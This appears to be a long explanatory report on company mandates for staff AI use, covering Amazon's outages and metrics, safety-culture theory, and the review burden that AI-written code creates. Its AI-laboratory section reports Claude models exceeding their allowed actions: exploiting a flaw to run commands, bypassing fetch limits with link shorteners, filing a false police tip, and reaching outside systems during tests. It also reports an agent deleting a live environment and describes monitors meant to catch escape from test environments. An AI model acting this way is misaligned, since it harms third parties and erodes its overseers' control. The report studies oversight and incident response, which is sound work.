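Goldman Sachs can see how much AI each employee uses, but its technology chief, Marco Argenti, does not think tracking individuals is useful. He compares it to football, where one player can run more without the team scoring more goals, because the players also need to pass the ball. Argenti oversees 12,000 engineers and measures how quickly their teams turn an idea into a working feature, including the time colleagues spend reviewing and testing. Goldman has not published a comparison that separates AI's effect from other causes.

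Airbnb's technology chief, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said his team tracked the amount and quality of work instead of tokens and that "usage took care of itself", according to the market research firm IDC (2026). The cloud storage company Box expected staff to use AI, but its chief executive, Aaron Levie, says it never had leaderboards ranking them by use. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offered its best AI users raises of 2% to 4%, based on the time and money they saved and how widely colleagues adopted their methods. These measures are closer to business results than a token count is, but time savings are hard to judge if they rest on employees' own estimates.

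Unlike the companies in the table, OpenAI has published estimates of how often AI agents succeed at the work its staff give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the estimates, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

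Given these differences, a single usage target for everyone makes little sense. Suppose each task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and a person must redo every failed attempt from scratch. Over ten tasks, an agent that succeeds 79% of the time saves about 24 hours but requires ten hours of checking, for a net gain of about 14 hours. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time saves only 7.5 hours, for a net loss of 2.5. An engineer whose tasks have the lower success rate would be right to use the agent less, and a quota would penalize that choice.

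In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% from September. That daily figure is more than Uber's cap for a whole month, although providing the service costs OpenAI less than the list price. OpenAI said part of the rise could come from researchers switching to more expensive models, so a large jump in spending does not necessarily mean that people are doing more with AI. In an earlier post, *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reported that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

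The success rates are much more informative than these usage figures, but they have limits. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they assigned more monitoring and less of the harder coding, the overall rate would rise even if the agents had not improved at either. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents, which suggests the agents are very valuable to them, but the question was hypothetical. OpenAI also sells these agents, and its figures describe the tools rather than the effect of a mandate.

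### What public memos cannot show

A memo without figures shows that the company did not use evidence to persuade its staff, but the company may still have had good evidence. Shopify's engineers already had several AI coding tools when Lütke wrote his memo, so he may have seen internal data on what those tools did. Companies often keep such data private because it could help competitors or because the results are disappointing.

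Memos also record leaders' views, which staff may not share. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees in which 75% of leaders but only 45% of employees considered their company's use of AI over the past year a success. Leaked documents and anonymous interviews give some of the employees' side, but people with a complaint are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than people who find a mandate reasonable.

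Companies that never issued a mandate are the hardest to study, because they have no memo to leak or policy to reverse. Some may have run a pilot, found no benefit and stopped without announcing it. Others may have found that staff took up AI without being told to, as Al-Dahle describes at Airbnb. If companies without mandates gained as much from AI as Shopify or Meta did, the mandates added little, but that comparison can't be made using only documents from companies that had them.

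## The Amazon case, 2025 to 2026

Amazon has left a fuller public record of its AI mandate than most companies, because journalists obtained several internal documents and Amazon published replies to their reports. The record covers a usage target, then outages that the press linked to AI tools, and finally a revised policy in October 2026. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to defend them when something breaks.

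### The goal, the tool and the tracking

Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, and that this target could rise, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This was a low target. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, had said in 2025 that about 80% of developers were already using AI "in some way" every day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. If he was counting the same people and the same kinds of use, Amazon had met the target before the press reported it. Garman also called the share of code written by AI a "silly metric", so at least one senior leader doubted such measures early on.

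Other goals were much more ambitious. People Matters, a publication for personnel managers, describes an internal document that set goals for most teams to release software three times as fast and for at least 25 teams to produce ten times as much. By comparison, the software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests. Amazon's most senior executives tracked progress by usage rates, monthly active users and a count of "Value Deriving Events", a name that presupposes the events create value. In the company's supply chain technology unit, every candidate for promotion had to answer questions about using AI, according to *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*. Previously, only candidates for more senior posts had to answer them.

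Amazon also steered its engineers toward Kiro, its own coding tool, which can change software and computer systems from plain-English instructions. In a November 2025 memo, two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told staff that Kiro was now the recommended tool and asked them to help improve it, as The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports. They added that Amazon did not plan to support more tools from other companies, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn’t Good Enough*. The memo came a week after Amazon made Kiro more widely available to customers.

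Restricting the choice of tools made the usage figures harder to interpret, because an engineer who rarely used Kiro might have preferred Anthropic's Claude Code. Some engineers complained that they could not use Claude Code freely at work, even though AWS customers could get it through Amazon. Tangermann reports that Amazon later gave staff access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though a spokesperson said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. By then, employees had also criticized the company's approach to AI in an open letter.

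### The December 2025 interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire, a technology news site.

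Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries and could have happened with any tool or with manual changes. Amazon did not deny in the statement that Kiro deleted the environment.

The two accounts are therefore closer than the headlines suggested, because one event can involve both user error and AI error. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it changes a live system, but here it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but a human engineer with the same excessive permissions might not have deleted a working system.

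Whether AI tools make such events more likely depends on how often changes fail with and without them. If engineers with too much access delete something vital once in 10,000 changes, and AI agents with the same access do so once in 2,000, the agents will cause five times as many outages over the same number of changes. An Amazon spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools" (quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). Only Amazon has the data to check this. Even if AI does not raise the failure rate per change, a company that triples its releases, as Amazon wanted most teams to do, will have three times as many failures unless it also makes each release safer.

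The paper's sources also described an earlier disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which division it happened in, and there is very little public information about what happened.

After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would be a sensible precaution on either account of the cause. Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, agrees with Amazon that an engineer who runs an agent without safeguards is responsible for the result. But he adds in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (2026) that companies that reward engineers for using agents as much as possible should expect overuse. Nobody has published evidence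 that the 80% goal influenced the engineers who used Kiro that day.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. During the longest, a six-hour outage, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed that outage at the time to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the retail site, devoted much of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages.

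The Financial Times and CNBC saw internal documents prepared for that meeting. Orosz quotes the Financial Times's report at length, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes both outlets' findings. Amazon answered in a public statement.

| Point | Press reports | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" | One recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
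| What went wrong | Safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established" | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
| The briefing note | Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting | Does not mention the deletion |
| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

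Some of these differences come from wording. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if a person wrote every line of code. Amazon's statement also covers a shorter period, concerning a few outages within a week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several incidents over those months even if only one of the March outages involved an AI tool.

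The approval rule is harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have proposed it without the company adopting it, or the extra checks may have applied to every change in critical systems, whether or not anyone used AI. The second possibility fits his promise, quoted by The HR Digest, of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. Many other outlets reported the rule, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, but they relied on the same Financial Times story, so their reports are not independent evidence for it.

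The deletion is equally ambiguous. An editor might have removed the reference to protect Amazon's AI products, or because engineers had checked the incidents and found that AI was not to blame. Amazon could easily support the second explanation by publishing its internal reviews of the incidents, which it calls Correction of Error reports. The reports would need to state whether an AI tool wrote, suggested or carried out the change that caused each severe incident since mid-2025. Without them, outsiders can tell that someone at Amazon initially considered AI a contributing factor, but not whether that person was right.

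### Layoffs as another explanation

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Losing people who know how old systems work could cause outages even when AI isn't involved, and could also make AI mistakes harder to catch. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, points out that mandatory peer review depends on the kind of staff Amazon had been laying off.

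The timing is some evidence that layoffs were not the whole explanation. If the briefing note was right that the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, it started before the October cuts, though after Amazon had cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. The later cuts may still have made the March outages more frequent or slower to fix.

Amazon could separate the two causes by comparing teams that had heavy staff losses, heavy AI use, both, or neither. If incidents rose only in teams with both, each cause would have made the other more dangerous. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a team that loses people may turn to AI to cope. AI may also have helped motivate the cuts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, predicted in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people, but he later attributed the October layoffs to "culture".

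### The October 2026 memo

Amazon next had trouble with a leaderboard called Kirorank, which scored employees on their use of Kiro. Some staff had AI agents do pointless tasks to move up the ranking, and Amazon paid for the computing. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the company closed the leaderboard in May, but Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, places these events in June. Amazon said the leaderboard had never been an approved tool, and Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The company now also tracks "normalised deployments", a measure meant to show how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Tilo still lists the goal of more than 80% weekly use.

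*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo that Amazon published to its software engineers and their managers on October 27, 2026. In the memo, senior engineers explained why a new description of the engineer's role focuses on results for customers, the business and the team. They wrote that any definition of good AI practice would look out of date within a year. They preferred to measure long-term outcomes but found these slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends, so in some cases Amazon had relied on token usage, adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes. "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are," they wrote.

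They still thought it appropriate for engineers to use the same metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organization's performance. They wrote that the metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that people and teams who did not adopt AI were falling behind. They said engineers whose work gained nothing from current tools should document why and tell their manager, because this was "a finding, not a failing". Tilo reports that managers should look at teams at the 10th percentile of adoption to understand why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams at the 90th to check that heavy use brings matching results.

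### Whether the instructions fit together

Taken literally, these instructions are consistent. Teams that deliver more may currently use more tokens, even though any team could use more tokens without delivering anything. A manager can also investigate low use with an open mind. If an engineer maintains an obscure system that AI tools handle badly, the manager should learn this, record it and not press the engineer to use the tools more.

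The incentives are less consistent. An engineer who reports that AI doesn't help must spend time proving it and risks seeming to fall behind. Opening the tool once a week takes a minute and counts toward the 80% goal. In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Neely (2026), a consultant on technology and governance, writes that the company welcomes negative findings but counts the people who opt out. Neely expects engineers to judge for themselves which matters more for their careers. According to Tilo, Amazon's memo doesn't specify whether the metrics affect formal reviews or promotions, so its engineers face the same uncertainty as Meta's.

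Monitoring the 10th percentile also has no natural stopping point. If 100 teams all used AI well, ten would still have the lowest usage, and their managers would still have to explain it. A fixed threshold based on results would avoid this. Amazon could also exempt engineers from the low-use list once their manager accepts their reasons. It would then learn more about its tools, because engineers who expect a fair hearing have less reason to run a few pointless queries instead of reporting a bad result.

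### What would support the claimed correlation

Amazon attributes the correlation partly to "frontier teams", those that have embraced AI most. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no figures for these teams' gains, but other articles give examples. Bishop's *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026) describes an AWS team called Velocity Labs that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, an article on the site of a Hong Kong adult-education college, describes six AWS engineers who took 76 days to finish a project originally planned to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months.

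Those figures imply that each engineer worked 24 to 36 times as fast as planned, far above the 4.5-fold gain the article gives for frontier teams generally. But nobody did the project with 30 developers, and the estimate may have been much too high. Both examples are also successes that someone chose to publicize. They show that small teams can now build things very quickly, but they don't show that teams using twice as many tokens usually deliver more.

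Usage and results can also correlate when AI speeds nobody up. Ten teams might build new services, use AI for most of their work and release 12 features a quarter, while ten others maintain old payment systems, rarely use AI and release four. The correlation across the 20 teams would be very strong, even if the first ten had released just as much before they had AI. Such differences are likely at Amazon, which runs very old and very new systems, and He and colleagues found that AI helped more in newer code.

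A better test would follow each team over time and compare its results in months of heavier and lighter AI use, as Heilman and colleagues did with Microsoft's engineers. The results should include things customers notice, such as how long a requested feature takes to arrive and how often the service fails. Counts of code changes would not be suitable. In the memo, people who are not "increasing output metrics" count as falling behind, so a correlation between AI use and those metrics would be partly circular.

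Even a strong result from that test might not justify pushing reluctant teams to use more AI. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), an AWS engineer's talk on a pilot with 50 teams, links the larger gains to deliberate changes in how teams worked. If those changes produced the gains, a team that uses more tokens but works as before should gain little. Amazon has enough teams to test the push itself in a randomized trial. It could give training and a usage goal to a randomly chosen half of its low-adoption teams one quarter before the rest.

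### Fashion, escalation or a reasonable bet

Parts of the case fit Abrahamson's account of management fashion. Amazon acted like one of his fashion setters when it wrote that its vision for engineers "can serve as a model for our customers". It also dropped its leaderboard and criticized tokenmaxxing in the same months as other large technology companies. But Amazon had its own reasons, since its employees had gamed the ranking and increased its costs. Imitation would be the better explanation if Amazon had made these changes before those problems arose.

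The evidence for escalation is weaker. Amazon kept its usage goal after the outages and defended its tools in two unusually blunt public statements. But it also added peer review, allowed engineers to use rivals' tools and told them to report where AI fails. More importantly, a few outages are weak evidence that AI was harming the company overall, so keeping the goal was not necessarily a mistake. Treadwell had signed the memo promoting Kiro and later led the review of the retail outages, which created a risk of self-justification. However, the note for his meeting originally listed AI as a factor, so his role did not prevent the suspicion from being recorded.

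Rational early adoption explains more of what Amazon did. Its leaders expected AI to become central to software engineering, accepted that good practice was still unknown, ran a pilot and revised their guidance as they learned. This defense is weakest for the retail site, where a six-hour checkout failure is expensive. If the briefing note was accurate, engineers were using AI in new ways on important systems before the company had established safeguards, and "controlled friction" came only after the outages. A careful early adopter would have put safeguards in place first, whether or not AI caused those failures.

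The Amazon case shows that executives do not always defend a mandate's metrics after adopting them, since Amazon's leaders publicly called theirs deeply flawed. But one company's history cannot establish how often AI-assisted changes cause outages, or whether the 80% goal made outages more frequent. Testing the goal's effect would require a comparison with similar companies that had AI tools but no usage goal over the same months. Amazon is also an unusual company to generalize from, because millions of shoppers notice when its website fails and journalists ask why. A smaller firm could have the same trouble with an AI agent and fix it without outsiders hearing of it.

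## Effects on safety culture

Amazon's outages are hard to attribute to its AI usage goal, partly because a serious failure usually has several causes that build up over months or years. Safety researchers therefore study an organization's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people notice hazards, report them and act on them. Requiring staff to use AI could weaken those habits by pushing them to produce more than anyone can check. There is fairly good evidence that AI tools increase the amount of work to check, but very little evidence that the requirements cause more accidents.

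### What a safety culture consists of

The British psychologist James Reason argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that a safe organization is well informed, with managers who know where its hazards are. This knowledge depends on a reporting culture, in which people report their own errors and near misses. They do this only in a just culture, where they trust the organization to punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. Reason added a flexible culture, in which the people with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions whatever their rank, and a learning culture, in which the organization draws the right conclusions from reports and changes how people work.

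A mandate could put pressure on each of these. Suppose an engineer follows an AI assistant's bad advice and breaks a payment system. If the company blames the engineer, colleagues may stop mentioning AI when they report faults, and the company will learn less about how the tool fails. During the repair, an engineer who knows the payment system should be able to block further AI-written changes without asking the executive who set the usage target. Afterwards, adding a test that catches the same fault would help more than telling everyone to be careful.

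### How departures from a standard become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organization full of careful people can come to accept a serious hazard. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and its designers had expected hot gas would never damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

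Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no accident has followed yet. She concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to stay on schedule, but that pressure over costs and deadlines had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. A company that looks only for violations of its code review policy could therefore miss the problem, because it may have relaxed the policy along with the practice.

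A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights would happen about 38% of the time. If a software team merges 100 changes without human review, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the team has about a 90% chance of seeing no outage. It may then conclude that it never needed reviewers. The team would need about 3,000 changes without an outage to be 95% confident that the risk per change was below 1 in 1,000.

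Dropping a check can still be a sound decision. If a company plants faults in a sample of changes and its automated tests catch them as reliably as its reviewers do, it has evidence that it can safely review less. A team that stops reviewing only because nothing has gone wrong so far lacks that evidence.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why organizations can drift toward accidents even when nobody decides to take more risk. Managers try to cut costs, and staff try to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures tend to move everyday practice toward the boundary of safe operation. In a system with several layers of protection, weakening one layer usually has no visible effect, so people can't tell how close they are to the boundary. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to cope near it,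 because a safety campaign counters the drift only while it lasts.

A target for merged code changes can add to both pressures. Managers want more changes from the same staff, and the easiest way for a reviewer to keep up is to approve changes without reading them closely. Automated tests may catch the first few faults that reviewers miss, which makes quick approvals look harmless. AI can also ease the pressure, for example by writing tests that engineers previously had no time to write.

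### From an adoption target to an incident

These theories suggest how a mandate might lead to an accident. An adoption target raises the number of changes, reviewers check each one less carefully, the team gets used to small failures, and eventually a change causes a serious incident. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

There is fairly strong evidence that AI increases the number of changes, though most of it concerns use of the tools rather than mandates to use them. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) summarizes an analysis by CircleCI, which sells automated testing, of more than 28 million automated runs of tests and releases. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. Many companies with a mandate may therefore never have the large increase in changes that the argument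 depends on.

There is moderate evidence that people check work less thoroughly as its volume grows, as happened at the software company that doubled its output. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which reviewers faced more contributions than they could absorb, from authors who might not fully understand what they had submitted. Asking the author why a piece of code is there helps a reviewer less if the author accepted it from an AI tool without working out the reason.

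Tired reviewers may also miss more. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, call this "oversight fatigue" and point out that productivity figures rarely include the mental effort of supervising AI. Their position paper does not measure the effect, but older research on automation supports the concern. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automated systems less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that both experts and beginners do this. Much of that research involved tasks such as flying aircraft, so the size of the effect could be quite different in code review.

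The claim that teams under a mandate come to accept small failures has the weakest evidence. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise to see speed improve before stability, because "there's always pressure to move faster". He may be right that unstable releases are a passing stage, but a team that had lowered its standards could give the same explanation. A company could check for lowered standards by removing the dates from old incident reports and asking engineers to rate the incidents' severity again. If they rate as minor what their colleagues rated as serious two years earlier, and the systems are no better protected, their standards have probably slipped.

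### Studies of stability and security

The evidence for the final step, that weaker checking leads to more incidents, is mixed. DORA's surveys are the main evidence that AI use is associated with less stable software, meaning releases fail or need unplanned repairs more often. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), published by a maker of software development tools, compares DORA's results for 2024 and 2025. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% decrease in delivery speed and a 7.2% decrease in stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

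These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause. A company in a hurry might both adopt AI quickly and release software carelessly. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of good organizations and the problems of struggling ones. If so, the same mandate could do little harm to a team with thorough tests and a great deal to a team without them.

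Some widely shared figures on incidents are harder to interpret. In *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the blogger 7ynk3r writes that the model in a 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI assumes the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. The post also reports that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. Both increases could describe the same set of incidents only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half, but it usually rises when developers adopt AI. The two figures probably come from different samples or different kinds of average, so neither is a good estimate of what a company should expect.

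Experiments on whether AI assistants make code less secure have produced conflicting results. In a 2023 study, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure, which suggests that they relied on the tool too much. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues at New York University had 58 students write a program in C and found that those with an assistant introduced critical security faults at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both experiments used versions of OpenAI's Codex now several generations old, so they show that users can misjudge the safety of AI-written code but don't establish how secure such code is today.

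*Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, found no harm to maintenance. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they inherited had been written with AI. This is evidence against the claim that AI-assisted code is inherently harder to maintain. But the participants worked on one small application and had no usage target to meet, so the experiment did not test what happens when a whole company produces more code than it can review.

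### Why a flat failure rate can mislead

At the software company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the number of reversals may still have grown.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and has to revert 2% of them, or 20. If it then merges 3,000 changes a month and reverts them at the same rate, it has to revert 60. To keep the number at 20, it must cut the revert rate to a third of what it was, or about 0.67%. In general, the number of failures stays level only if the failure rate falls by the same factor as the number of changes grows. If the revert rate instead rose by a fifth, from 2% to 2.4%, the company would have 72 reverts a month, 3.6 times as many as at the start.

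A manager who sees only the 2% figure will think nothing has changed, while the engineers who repair failures have three times as much work. If each revert takes four hours, their monthly load rises from 80 hours to 240. Failures are also more likely to overlap. Twenty failures form 190 possible pairs and 60 form 1,770, so if they occur at random times, about nine times as many pairs will coincide. When failures overlap, engineers busy with one are slower to fix another, and two small faults can together cause an outage that neither would cause alone.

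More failures can be acceptable, because most reverts do little damage and the company also gets three times the benefit if the additional changes are as useful as the old ones. The total number of failures matters most where a single failure can do serious harm, such as exposing medical records, because a low failure rate per change does not help the people harmed.

The share of changes a company reverts can also stay flat because reviewers read less and notice fewer faults. The company should therefore track the number of serious incidents and how long each fault went unnoticed, as well as the revert rate.

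### AI laboratories

The stakes are different at AI laboratories, where AI can write some of the tests and monitors that staff use to keep AI under control. According to a securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

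If an engineer produces 45 times as much code, faults per line have to fall by about 98% to keep the total number of faults from rising. Some of the extra code may be wordier code or discarded experiments. But faults in safety work can be unusually hard to notice. Customers complain when a shopping site fails, but a monitor that fails to read some of a model's transcripts (records of what the model did) raises fewer alerts, which makes the model look safer.

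Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

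Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent police a false tip about a murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The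 police called the delay "unacceptable".

Another incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case, from January.

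These incidents are relevant because AI can act far more often than people can check, and a company that greatly increases its use of AI takes on the same problem. No published account links any of them to an AI adoption mandate. Most happened while Anthropic was testing its models, which it would do whether or not it required staff to use them. They are also not clear examples of normalization of deviance, since nobody at Anthropic is known to have seen the false tip and accepted it.

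Anthropic's record is mixed by Reason's standards. It published the incidents, widened its search after finding that its first one was incomplete, and switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. These steps are signs of a reporting and learning culture. But its staff learned of some actions only by searching old records, too late to prevent them.

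### Practices that heavy AI use requires

When an AI agent acts on live systems, reviewing its work afterwards is often too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably have missed the false tip, because the task allowed Claude to visit websites. A rule against submitting any form without someone's approval would have been safer than a list of forbidden actions, because such a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

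Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic later built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report when Anthropic tested them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because engineers who know about a failure can usually design a check that catches it. A better test would have people who did not build the tools invent new kinds of misbehavior for the tools to block. Outside review can also help. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the October report by calling for independent verification. The January case supports this idea, since Anthropic found it while preparing records for an outside investigator.

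Ordinary companies need practices that match the risk of each change. In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry recommends that senior staff review AI-assisted changes that affect critical functions, and that companies simulate outages before they deploy AI agents. Choudhuri and colleagues developed guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers and tested the guidelines a year later with 258 other developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer. Those developers said they gave AI work whose results they could verify and kept judgment and accountability for themselves. Most said they wanted to adopt the guidelines, though people may endorse a careful practice and still abandon it when a deadline approaches.

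Such practices take time, so a company that sets an output target should count reviewing as output too. It could also stop merging changes into a critical system whenever the review queue exceeds a fixed limit. Engineers would then know when they were producing more than they could safely check, which would make Rasmussen's boundary visible to them.

### When AI makes checking stronger

AI can also check more material than people can. After the January case was discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The false tip was discovered only later, but this does not show that the search failed, because it was meant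 to find more serious incidents.

The effect of AI review on software safety depends on whether it adds to human review or replaces it. Suppose a company's engineers introduce 100 faults a month, a human reviewer catches 60% of them, and an AI reviewer catches 70%. The table shows how many faults get through review before and after the number of changes triples.

| Who reviews the changes | Missed out of 100 faults | Missed out of 300 faults |
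|---|---|---|
| A person | 40 | 120 |
| An AI tool | 30 | 90 |
| Both, if each misses faults independently | 12 | 36 |
| Both, if the person catches nothing the tool missed | 30 | 90 |

The AI tool is the better reviewer in this example, but a company that replaces its human reviewers with it while tripling its output goes from 40 missed faults to 90. If the company uses both, it can triple its output and still miss slightly fewer faults than before, but only if people catch faults that the tool misses. They may catch very few if they see that the tool has approved a change and only skim it, so the company could ask them to record their own verdict before seeing the tool's. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, which is a reason to use a different model or a different method, such as automated tests.

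A company could measure this by planting harmless faults in a random sample of changes and assigning each change to human review, AI review or both. The results would show which arrangement catches the most faults, and repeating the test every few months would show whether people were paying less attention. The company would also need to compare the number of serious incidents in similar systems with and without the new review process. If incidents stayed level or fell while the number of changes tripled, AI would have strengthened checking enough to keep up with the extra work.

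## Dissent and silence among engineers

Engineers who review AI-written code every day can often notice careless checking before it appears in the incident figures. This helps their company only if they tell someone who can act on it. Researchers call speaking up in this way "employee voice" and withholding such concerns "silence". A usage target can make silence the safer choice, even for an engineer who wants the company's use of AI to succeed.

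### Why people keep quiet

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often stay silent because of how their organization works rather than because they are timid. Many managers dislike negative feedback and believe that employees mainly look after themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers therefore centralize decisions and create few ways for staff to give feedback, and staff conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with their boss.

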